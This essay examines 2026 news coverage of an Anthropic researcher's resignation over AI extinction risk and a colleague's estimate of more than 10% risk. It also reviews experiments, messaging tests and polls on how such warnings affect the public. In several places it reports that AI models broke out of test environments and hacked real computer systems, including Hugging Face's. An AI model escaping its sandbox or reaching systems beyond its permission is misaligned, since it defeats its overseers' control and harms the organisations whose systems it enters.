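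The BBC gave the fullest short account of Hubinger's view. It included his odds, the ten-year timeframe and the low risk from current models, and noted that he had not explained how AI would kill everyone. Some readers noticed the same gap. When lamplighter (2026) posted an extract from the CBS story on the discussion site Drudge Retort, under the title *Anthropic Researcher says More Than 10% Chance AI 'could Kill All Humans'*, one commenter asked how AI could kill the people of North Sentinel Island, who live apart from the rest of the world.

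AI may have helped produce one of the more accurate versions. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), a syndicated page from the Alaska talk radio station 650 KENI, is tagged "ai-assisted". The headline replaces the ten-year period with "Soon", but the text keeps the period, the odds, the low current risk and the admission that Anthropic has no clear plan. It therefore contains more of Hubinger's claim than the AP story does. The tag doesn't show how much of the page AI wrote.

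The Washington Times (2026) reported Coxon as saying that the technology was "gambling with our lives", when he had accused the two companies. A check of all seven elements would miss this change. The outcome, odds and date are unaffected, but a reader who blames the technology may not ask what the companies should do differently.

### Trade titles

Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* includes both speakers, the odds and the ten-year timeframe in its headline. Below it, the computer hardware site added that the odds were "just slightly less than the Jets' 2026 playoff odds", referring to the New York Jets, an American football team. The joke gives readers a familiar sense of scale, since unlikely teams do sometimes reach the playoffs. It also makes the warning easier to laugh at, as SARF would predict of a symbol that marks a claim as unserious. However, the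 comparison requires an exact figure, and Hubinger gave only a minimum.

The article's first sentence softened the claim further by presenting Hubinger as reassuring the public that the company was "trying its best". In his post, those words are a concession before he admits that Anthropic has no plan.

Leong's headline at HotHardware described Coxon as a safety researcher, but he had worked on making models more capable and had changed his mind about building them. From the headline, readers may conclude that the people in charge of protection have given up.

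Other trade publications were more careful. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) kept the two men's claims and deadlines separate. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* said Coxon's argument was more specific than the summaries suggested. According to the article, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure it was under, but he hadn't called it fake.

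The story also reached a trade with no technical interest in AI. *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* (2026) appeared in Human Resources Director, a magazine whose readers have a professional interest in why employees quit.

### Finance titles and the share offering

Nolan reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for an initial public offering and was aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion. She included this context without making the resignation sound like a stunt, and she quoted Hubinger and Marks at length. She also dated Coxon's post to Monday instead of Tuesday.

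Nolan compared Hubinger's odds with the 10% median from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which she called a similar figure. The survey's question had no ten-year limit. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% over all time and far lower for the next decade, so the matching numbers don't show that Hubinger's view was typical.

*Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, in the London business paper City AM, reported Hubinger's odds and time period correctly but wrongly valued Anthropic at $183 billion, less than a tenth of the figure Nolan reported for the listing.

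*Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026), from the television channel Fox Business, has an accurate headline with the right odds and decade. But in the page title, which appears in browser tabs and often in search results, a "senior Anthropic official admits" that the extinction risk "is greater than 10 percent". "Admits" implies that the company had been hiding a fact, and "official" suggests that Hubinger spoke for the company. The page title also omits his "I personally think".

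Nolan expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to disclose risks, "perhaps existential ones", in the prospectus that US regulators require before a company sells shares. Lawyers write the risk section and have good reason to list every danger, because investors may sue over one the company left out, so its wording has a different purpose from a post on X. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October. One Fortune story that month focused on the share structure, which gives public shareholders almost no control. Readers can now compare the filing with Hubinger's public statements to see whether the company told investors the same thing.

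### Gossip and viral news

The most sensational coverage also included the longest extract from Coxon's posts. *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns in Chilling Message* (Gura, 2026), published on the American gossip site RadarOnline, called the posts a "viral rant" and a "scary alarm". The site filed the story under "OMG!" and illustrated it with a still credited to a film studio. But Gura got the deadline right and quoted most of the thread, including parts that the AP and Nolan left out. In one of those parts, Coxon wrote that preventing a global race might need "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

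Gura's own sentences are less reliable than his quotations. He introduced that passage as a sign of optimism about people working together "to rise up", but in it Coxon says he doesn't feel that the world is on track to prevent a race.

*Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), from the viral news site Comic Sands, also called the posts a "rant", and an "alarming" one. "Rant" doesn't fit Coxon's measured paragraphs. It makes him sound angry and a little foolish, so the story can both frighten readers and lead them to dismiss him.

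At least one of the references to science fiction came from Coxon himself. In a television interview reported in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he said the development of AI didn't look very different from *Terminator*.

The headlines of twelve stories compare as follows. Several stories include in their text what the headline lacks.

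| Outlet | Type | Speaker | Outcome | Odds | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Broadcaster | Anthropic researcher | All humans die | More than 10% | None |
| Huamani | Wire service | Anthropic researcher | "Dangers" | None | None |
| 650 KENI | Radio | Anthropic researcher | All humans die | "Could" | "Soon" |
| Maxwell | Local news | Anthropic researcher | All humans die | 10% | Ten years |
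| Tom's Hardware | Trade | Safety researcher and departing employee | All humans die | More than 10% | Ten years |
| Leong | Trade | Safety researcher who quit | All humans die | "Could" | 2036 |
| Human Resources Director | Trade | Anthropic researcher | "Us all" die | "Could" | None |
| McGreevy | Finance | Anthropic researcher | All humans die | Over 10% | Ten years |
| City AM | Finance | Researcher and colleague | All humans die | "Could" | None |
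| Nolan | Finance | Anthropic researcher | "Gambling with our lives" | None | None |
| Gura | Gossip | "Whistleblower" | "Us all" die | "Could" | 2030 |
| Chen | AI news site | Jacob Coxon | "Us" die | 10% | 2030 |

Only Tom's Hardware and McGreevy gave Hubinger's full odds with his own deadline. Ten of the twelve headlines kept the outcome but only five have a number, as one would expect from the retelling experiments and SARF. Even outlets that cover the same industry differed. Of Tom's Hardware and HotHardware, one kept the speakers separate and the other merged them. Twelve headlines are too few to rank trade, finance and tabloid outlets, but careful and careless writers seem to differ at least as much as the types of outlet do.

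### Why this post spread

In *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*, a story on the conservative site The Daily Wire, Harding reported that Coxon's post had 86 million views by Wednesday morning. By Thursday afternoon, it had passed 150 million. Huamani wrote that the posts reached more than 100 million "people", but X counts views, and one person can account for several.

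Earlier resignations drew far smaller audiences. In the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared Coxon with Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Leike's post had 6.1 million views, and Sharma's had about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg thought Coxon's argument was not obviously different from the earlier ones and looked to the audience to explain the larger response.

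He gave most space to anger about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Polls found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% opposed having one nearby. People who already disliked the industry may have been more willing to believe the worst about it. But Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, and his post drew about a hundredth of Coxon's audience. Opposition grew after that, but by far less than a hundredfold. Anger about higher electricity bills is also different from fear of extinction, and nobody has shown that the people who shared Coxon's post also objected to data centres.

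Events over the summer offer a closer connection. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) thought these incidents gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue. In SARF's terms, they were small hazard events, which earlier warnings had lacked. Huamani described them before quoting Coxon.

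The wording differed more than Lichtenberg allowed. In the line he quotes, Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" but didn't mention deaths. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", but he blamed "a whole series of interconnected crises" as well as AI, and Gizmodo found the threat vague. Coxon named the outcome and gave a deadline, which made his post easier to turn into a headline. Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hinton had put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20% years earlier without anything like this response.

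Axios judged that Coxon's warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger, who still worked at the company, backed it. Headlines support this, as the BBC, CBS, Fox Business, SFist and Tom's Hardware all led with Hubinger. SARF suggests that insiders who break ranks attract extra attention, but Hubinger hadn't left and had defended his employer. His seniority or the figure he supplied may have mattered more to editors than any rebellion. It is unclear how many views he added to Coxon's own post, since he replied the same night, before it was possible to see how the post would have done alone.

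Luck is another factor. Lichtenberg cites research on cascades, in which an early accident, such as which account reposts first, can decide what takes off. Coxon also helped his warning spread. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*, the Wall Street Journal was first to report his comments, and Forlini describes a media tour that began the day he posted.

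Three or four resignations are too few to show how much each cause contributed. Hubinger's support and the summer's incidents are better explanations than data centres, because both concerned the danger Coxon was describing and came at about the right time. Chance probably explains much of why the post drew 150 million views rather than 15 million.

### Marketing, distraction, vagueness and false precision

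Many people suspected the warning was a sales pitch. Axios reported the accusation that AI companies play up the danger to raise their valuations and bring about regulation that favors the largest firms. Some observers saw Hubinger's post as "fear marketing" ahead of the share offering, while others saw it as a blunder.

Coxon gave a good answer for himself in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This doesn't apply to Hubinger, who stayed, but telling future shareholders that the company has no plan for controlling its main product would be unlikely to help sell them stock. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* relays the company's milder reply to WIRED, that it had consistently acknowledged both the benefits and the dangers of AI.

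Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, because a technology powerful enough to end civilisation must also be able to handle office email. Coxon's lost shares don't count against this argument, which is about the effects of warnings rather than the motives behind them. But Serazio needs evidence that frightening claims attract customers or investors. His own study of more than 70 television commercials for AI found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, so companies seem to prefer selling convenience when they pay for advertising.

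Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, treated the warning as closer to blackmail in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The title turned one employee's personal estimate into a company's threat. Newport's anger has a reasonable basis, since it is fair to ask why a company keeps building something its own staff consider lethal. But a threat makes harm conditional on what the victim does, and Hubinger demanded nothing.

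On Slashdot, a commenter called the story "just a distraction" from the water and electricity that AI uses and the pollution it causes. People have made this objection since at least 2023, and researchers have tested it in experiments on readers. Lichtenberg's account of September suggests instead that anger about data centres helped the extinction warning spread. Coverage of one concern may take newspaper space from the other and still make readers worry more about both.

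Several journalists objected to how little Coxon revealed. Forlini quoted the technology writer Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle because he had disclosed no private information. Krietzberg's point also applies to the coverage by Gura, Raw Story and Axios, which used the word "whistleblower". That word leads readers to expect secret wrongdoing, but Coxon had offered an opinion about a danger that his former employers openly discuss.

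Forlini complained that Coxon failed to say what anyone should do, a point repeated in the headline of another version of her column, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*. She was right that he proposed no law and gave no examples of misconduct. But he did mention a temporary ban on improving models, which RadarOnline reported and her column left out. The Next Web's remark that the summaries had oversimplified his argument is fair on this point.

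In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, software engineer Jake Gold (2026) argued that laypeople who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science assume it rests on data and expertise. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold accepts that engineers use such figures among themselves to compare beliefs, but he wants them to warn the public without numbers.

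He is right that many readers will assume the figure rests on more evidence than it does, and most headlines made this worse by dropping "I personally think". But readers learn little from "could" alone, as the survey of chief executives showed. Hubinger's figure shows readers that he doesn't consider the possibility remote, and it gives other researchers a specific estimate to dispute. A better sentence for the public might have kept the number and added that it was a judgement with no data behind it.

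Axios took the warnings as sincere. In a note to readers it called them "impossible to validate or appraise", but said that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened over several months. Marks's remark that the most senior employees tend to be the most concerned also suggests sincerity. Sincere people can be wrong about what AI will do, so this is evidence only of what insiders believe. If Coxon is right that executives tone down their fears for the press, then even accurate quotes have understated what those executives believe, and comparing the stories with the interviews would not reveal this.

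## Experiments on what readers take from extinction coverage

Critics say warnings like Coxon's distract from AI's present harms, which is partly a claim about readers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants who read headlines about AI threatening humanity thought AI somewhat more capable of doing so. Their ratings of present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, mostly stayed the same or rose.

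### The distraction experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. One group read five headlines about existential risk from AI, each with its opening text. Other groups read five about AI's immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not tone.

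Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how extinction headlines changed the average ratings. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi give no figure.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
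| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Could be chance, after a correction for the number of tests.

A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point on a five-point scale, so five headlines had a real but small effect. The only result that fits the distraction hypothesis is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 predictions, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the larger Study 3 found a slight rise instead.

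Participants in Study 3 thought present harms were more likely than existential ones but rated the impact of both about equally. Some of them probably weren't picturing everyone's death when they rated existential harms, since it would be strange to rate that about the same as present harms.

The finding became simpler as people passed it on. Hoes and Gilardi conclude in the article that they have no consistent evidence of systematic distraction, but its title uses an unqualified "do not distract". A commentator wrote in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The University of Zurich's press release, published on AlphaGalileo as *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, led with a different result and used "alarming" loosely to describe ratings of capability and likelihood.

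### What five headlines cannot show

Hoes and Gilardi report no later follow-up, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted. Their participants had also lived through the extinction coverage of 2023, so even the control group had probably come across the idea. The experiments therefore measured how a few more headlines affected people who had already seen some. Because every headline was in the style of the New York Times, the results provide little evidence about the effect of tabloid wording.

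A survey also gives people time to consider each danger in turn. Front pages, parliamentary timetables and research budgets have limited space, so extinction could crowd out other subjects there without changing any reader's opinion. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effect on agendas, funding and regulation as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms. The worry about crowding out is reasonable, since the extinction question had reached the White House and Downing Street by late 2023, as *Big bang, low bar* notes in its reply to Nature's editorial against doomsday talk.

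Critics who make the institutional version of the argument still need to show cause and effect. They often say that extinction talk feeds hype and investment, which draws effort away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT set off the investment, which made more people worry about extinction. It also asks why more investment would have to reduce work on present harms. To test how sustained coverage affects readers, researchers could randomly assign newsletter subscribers to different selections of AI news for several months. To test how it affects institutions, they would need to follow budgets, hearings and laws.

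### Single articles, videos and talks

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of extinction risks, ran the earliest tests of individual news items. In December 2022 it showed each of 500 Americans and Dutch people an article or video about AI and asked the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

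In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items, each seen by 50 people. Participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction. Of those who saw an item from The Economist, 52% added AI to their list or moved it up. The figure was 48% for interviews on CNN and CNBC and for a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and about 30% for two items from Fox News. Yudkowsky's article, which called for a complete shutdown, raised the average estimate most, by 11 percentage points. An article co-written by the Observatory's director, Otto Barten, was one of the two that raised it least, by about 4 points.

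The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets have more effect. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, while fewer than two-thirds had some trust in Fox News. But with 50 people per item, the gap between 52% and 48% is two people. The items also differed in speaker, length and argument, and the Fox News video raised the average estimate about as much as The Economist item did.

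Neither round had a control group. Someone who has just read about AI ending humanity, and is then asked what might end humanity, can easily guess what answer the researchers hope for. The increases therefore show that people understood the item and would repeat its message minutes later. The Observatory also reported that the share of people who mentioned AI before reading anything grew by 178% between the two rounds, but the rise from 6.9% to 12.3% is an increase of 78%.

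A master's student at Oxford used a stronger design, randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a frightening article about catastrophic AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two or no article. The frightening article raised the share who gave extinction risk the highest rating from 2% to 9%. It also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most, although readers found it less credible. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator, with no significant difference between them. The student wrote the articles herself and warned that she had tested too many things, but her results suggest that more fear does not necessarily increase support for every policy.

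The largest numbers come from an unusual audience, people at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him on stage. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

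That jump looks bigger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move in large steps. The average rose by 6 points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Those who knew little about the subject raised theirs by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answer, and two lowered it.

The audience chose to attend a talk about human extinction, and the speaker co-wrote the study. The question was also conditional on AI companies proceeding largely unimpeded. A headline such as "Harvard audience puts AI doom at 70%" would omit that condition, and many readers would assume the audience were Harvard academics, although about half worked outside academia.

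### Caveats and numbers

Hoes and Gilardi compared topics, the Observatory compared outlets and the Oxford student compared emotional tones. These comparisons can't show what happens when a writer removes the "if" or the probability from a claim and changes nothing else. The closest evidence on that comes from health, statistics and climate science.

Lewis Bott, a psychologist at Cardiff University, and colleagues tested whether caveats bore readers, as editors sometimes fear. The title of their paper, *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (2019), gives the main result. The caveats were sentences such as one saying that further research was needed. The research on health news found that readers are much less likely to notice a change of verb. People who read only the headline will not see a caveat in the text.

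Sources seem to lose little trust when they state their uncertainty in numbers. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported in 2020 that people trusted a statistic only slightly less when it came with a range, and that a verbal statement of uncertainty reduced trust more. Their experiments used figures such as unemployment, which are much more solid than a p(doom).

Words also convey probabilities less accurately than numbers do. David Budescu, a psychologist, and colleagues showed people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports, which use terms such as "very unlikely" with fixed meanings. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, and printing the numerical range beside the words reduced the error. If readers interpret extinction claims in the same way, a scientist who says that disaster is "very unlikely" may leave them more worried than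 one who says "under 10%". This is a reason to doubt Jake Gold's advice to warn the public without figures, though the studies did not test claims about human extinction.

### Do extinction messages move people to act?

Campaigners want people to sign petitions, write to politicians and vote, but someone can come to think a danger more likely without doing any of these. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction is the wrong subject for getting people to act. They think people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unconnected to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs and children first, then using the resulting public pressure to win broad safeguards, such as testing before release and independent audits, that would also cover catastrophic risks.

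An October 2025 experiment tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second last in most demographic groups.

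Each person saw each message about three times, so the ranking is probably reliable. It is harder to interpret, because the method only compares messages with one another. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether the lowest-ranked message still moves people more than no message would. Participants also predicted their own behaviour and were never given a petition to sign. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked theme may therefore be poor at producing political action.

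People are bad at predicting which messages will move them. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026), the researcher Ganga Shreedhar says that people asked for gentle, polite climate messages, but that urgent ones did better when her team tested them on 350,000 people. Messages about floods near people's homes also did well, which supports the advice to be concrete.

The psychological argument is also less well supported than the ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these three barriers apply to AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected opinion and policy despite showing mass death. They answer that people knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. If they are right, a deadly subject can mobilise people once they have seen something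 like it.

Their other evidence is that three years of prominent warnings produced no mass movement. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the 2023 Statement on AI Risk but stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when news outlets reported a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They admit that search traffic is a rough guide to public concern.

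The paper has no funding statement. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Three months before the message test, Seismic's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) presented the public as ready to act on personal harms from AI. In Women's Forum's *Sander Volten*, Seismic's founder describes using the media to "create urgency, and encourage action". The paper therefore tests a strategy that its authors' organisations already favoured. But the authors take extinction seriously and want policies that prevent it, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail.

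### A trial with a real petition

In a British experiment in March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a LessWrong forum post by a technology entrepreneur, environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

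Extinction came last again, this time in a randomised trial, which makes the finding much more credible. The scores appear to be scaled so that the best message gets 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers acted. The two studies disagree about which message works best. Jobs did best in the study by Trippenbach and colleagues, which had no messages about the environment. In Britain, messages about the environment did much better than messages about jobs.

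The post is a second-hand account, and it gets one of its other sources wrong. It describes Trippenbach and colleagues' third barrier as the need for a hero or a victim to rescue, but the barrier in the paper is that people engage poorly with dangers outside their own experience. The trial's figures may be right, but they are worth checking against the lab's own report. The lab also has a stake in being useful to campaigners. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request for message tests of this kind, it promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately and listed charitable foundations among its recent funders.

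Writers can also make distant dangers feel more personal. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia became more concerned after reading any of several stories about AI risks, and more so when the story had an identifiable victim. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), researchers at the University of Michigan had people write stories about their own lives in a possible future, with AI supplying details. The stories were about cuts to science funding and attacks on satellites, not extinction. Both risks felt about 0.37 standard deviations closer than they did after a ready-made story. But support for policy rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science, so making a danger feel close evidently does not guarantee support for acting on it.

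Campaigners may not have to choose between messages about present harms and messages about future catastrophe. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, reports how small groups of Americans reacted to messages in July and August. The version that worked with men and women on both sides of politics began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and finally turned to future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to give reliable percentages, and Engagious did not measure whether participants acted on the messages.

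### The objection from autumn 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that many people may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. Ten months later, Coxon's post passed 150 million views. The Existential Risk Observatory has also repeatedly asked groups of about 300 Americans to name three possible causes of human extinction. The share naming AI unprompted rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% after the summer of 2026. The last rise is larger than sampling error would easily explain. The Observatory warns that its method is rough and that the 34% means little by itself, but the change over time is hard to reconcile with a public that can't engage with the subject.

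The mobilisation argument can still hold, because attention and action are different. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay published a month after Coxon resigned, argues that people read the warning and were asking a chatbot for help within the hour. That is weak evidence of indifference, since people who use chatbots can want AI companies regulated, just as people who drive to work can support stricter limits on car exhaust. Signatures, donations, letters to politicians and votes would be better measures, but the essay's example of a reader at the dishwasher includes none of them.

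September was not a clean test of extinction messages either. Coxon's warning followed a summer in which AI models had broken into real computer systems, and the Observatory itself suggests that those incidents and faster AI progress raised awareness. Trippenbach and colleagues could fairly reply that the extinction claim spread once people had a concrete example to attach it to, much as *The Day After* drew on Hiroshima. All the message tests described here took place before Coxon resigned. Repeating the British trial now, with the same petition and a group that reads nothing about AI, would show whether the extinction message still comes last.

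## Polls, salience and policy demand

At the end of September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Four months earlier, a poll by the online magazine The Argument, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), found that only 6% of American voters placed AI among their two most important issues. The first result measures worry, which people report when a pollster raises a danger. The second measures salience, or how important people find an issue compared with others. Policy demand is a third measure, covering people's support for specific government action and the priority they give it. News about extinction could raise any one of these without changing the other two.

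### One question, asked since 2023

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* lists the polling firm YouGov as one of the few sources of long-run opinion data on AI. YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and usually combines those who are very and somewhat concerned.

| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
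|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | US adults | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| September 2026 | Liberals | 61% |
| September 2026 | Conservatives | 44% |

The first two figures come from YouGov (April 2023) and YouGov (November 2023). The third comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which reports a survey that used the same wording and was almost certainly YouGov's. The next two come from YouGov (2025).

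Concern fell for more than a year and then rose again. The drop from 46% to 36% is much too large to be due to chance. The rise from 37% to 43% in the spring of 2025 is barely larger than the difference that chance could produce between two samples of about 1,100 people.

The 22-word Statement on AI Risk came out between the April and November 2023 polls, in a year when coverage of AI surged, yet concern was slightly lower in November than in April. This fits poorly with the prediction, drawn from SARF, that worry rises and falls with the number of stories. However, worry may have jumped in June and faded by November, which two polls seven months apart would miss. Concern may also have already been high in April, because that poll came shortly after an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI work.

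Familiarity doesn't explain the fall well either. In another April 2023 poll, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, the figure was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, well above the average.

### Liberals and conservatives move apart

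In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, their 19-point rise adds only about five points to the national total. A news story about Americans growing more afraid would therefore mainly describe liberals.

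Some of the gap is older than the September warnings. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that in February and March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about "a technology", rather than AI specifically, ending the human race. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center published a survey from the same weeks, Matt Levendusky, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, found the "relative lack of partisan polarization on AI" striking. The two findings are compatible, because a nine-point gap is small by the standards of American politics.

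Six months earlier, in August 2025, the partisan gap was reversed. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 18% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. But the three-pick limit distorts the comparison, since 56% of Democrats used a pick on climate change and only 12% of Republicans did.

One explanation for the split is who gives and who rejects the warnings. President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, which may lead his supporters to discount them. In the July focus groups run by Engagious, moderators argued that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August groups instead heard about the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face and found the danger much more plausible. News coverage in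 September relied heavily on insiders' beliefs, the kind of evidence liberals had found more convincing.

A simpler explanation is that liberals are more alarmed about most things while a Republican is president. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, an October report for the polling firm Gallup, Saad (2026) notes that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. If that accounts for the split, conservatives' worry about AI should rise under the next Democratic president. The split also resembles the drift between groups that Busby and Onggo's work on distrust would predict.

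### Polls after the September warnings

The first large poll came within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of this believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

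Respondents also had to choose between two views of AI development, and 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that companies should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits.

By the time Public First started polling, Coxon's posts were no longer the only warning in the news. Amodei had published an essay calling on the leading companies to slow down together, and Altman and Musk had endorsed it. This makes it hard to tell whether respondents were reacting to the three executives or to Coxon, a single researcher.

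On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it. They were optimistic about what AI could do for science and concerned about jobs.

Quinnipiac University's national poll of adults, published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned, 38% very and 35% somewhat. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The poll also found that 86% wanted the government to require AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, while 9% were against.

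The last survey was by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, reports the results. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

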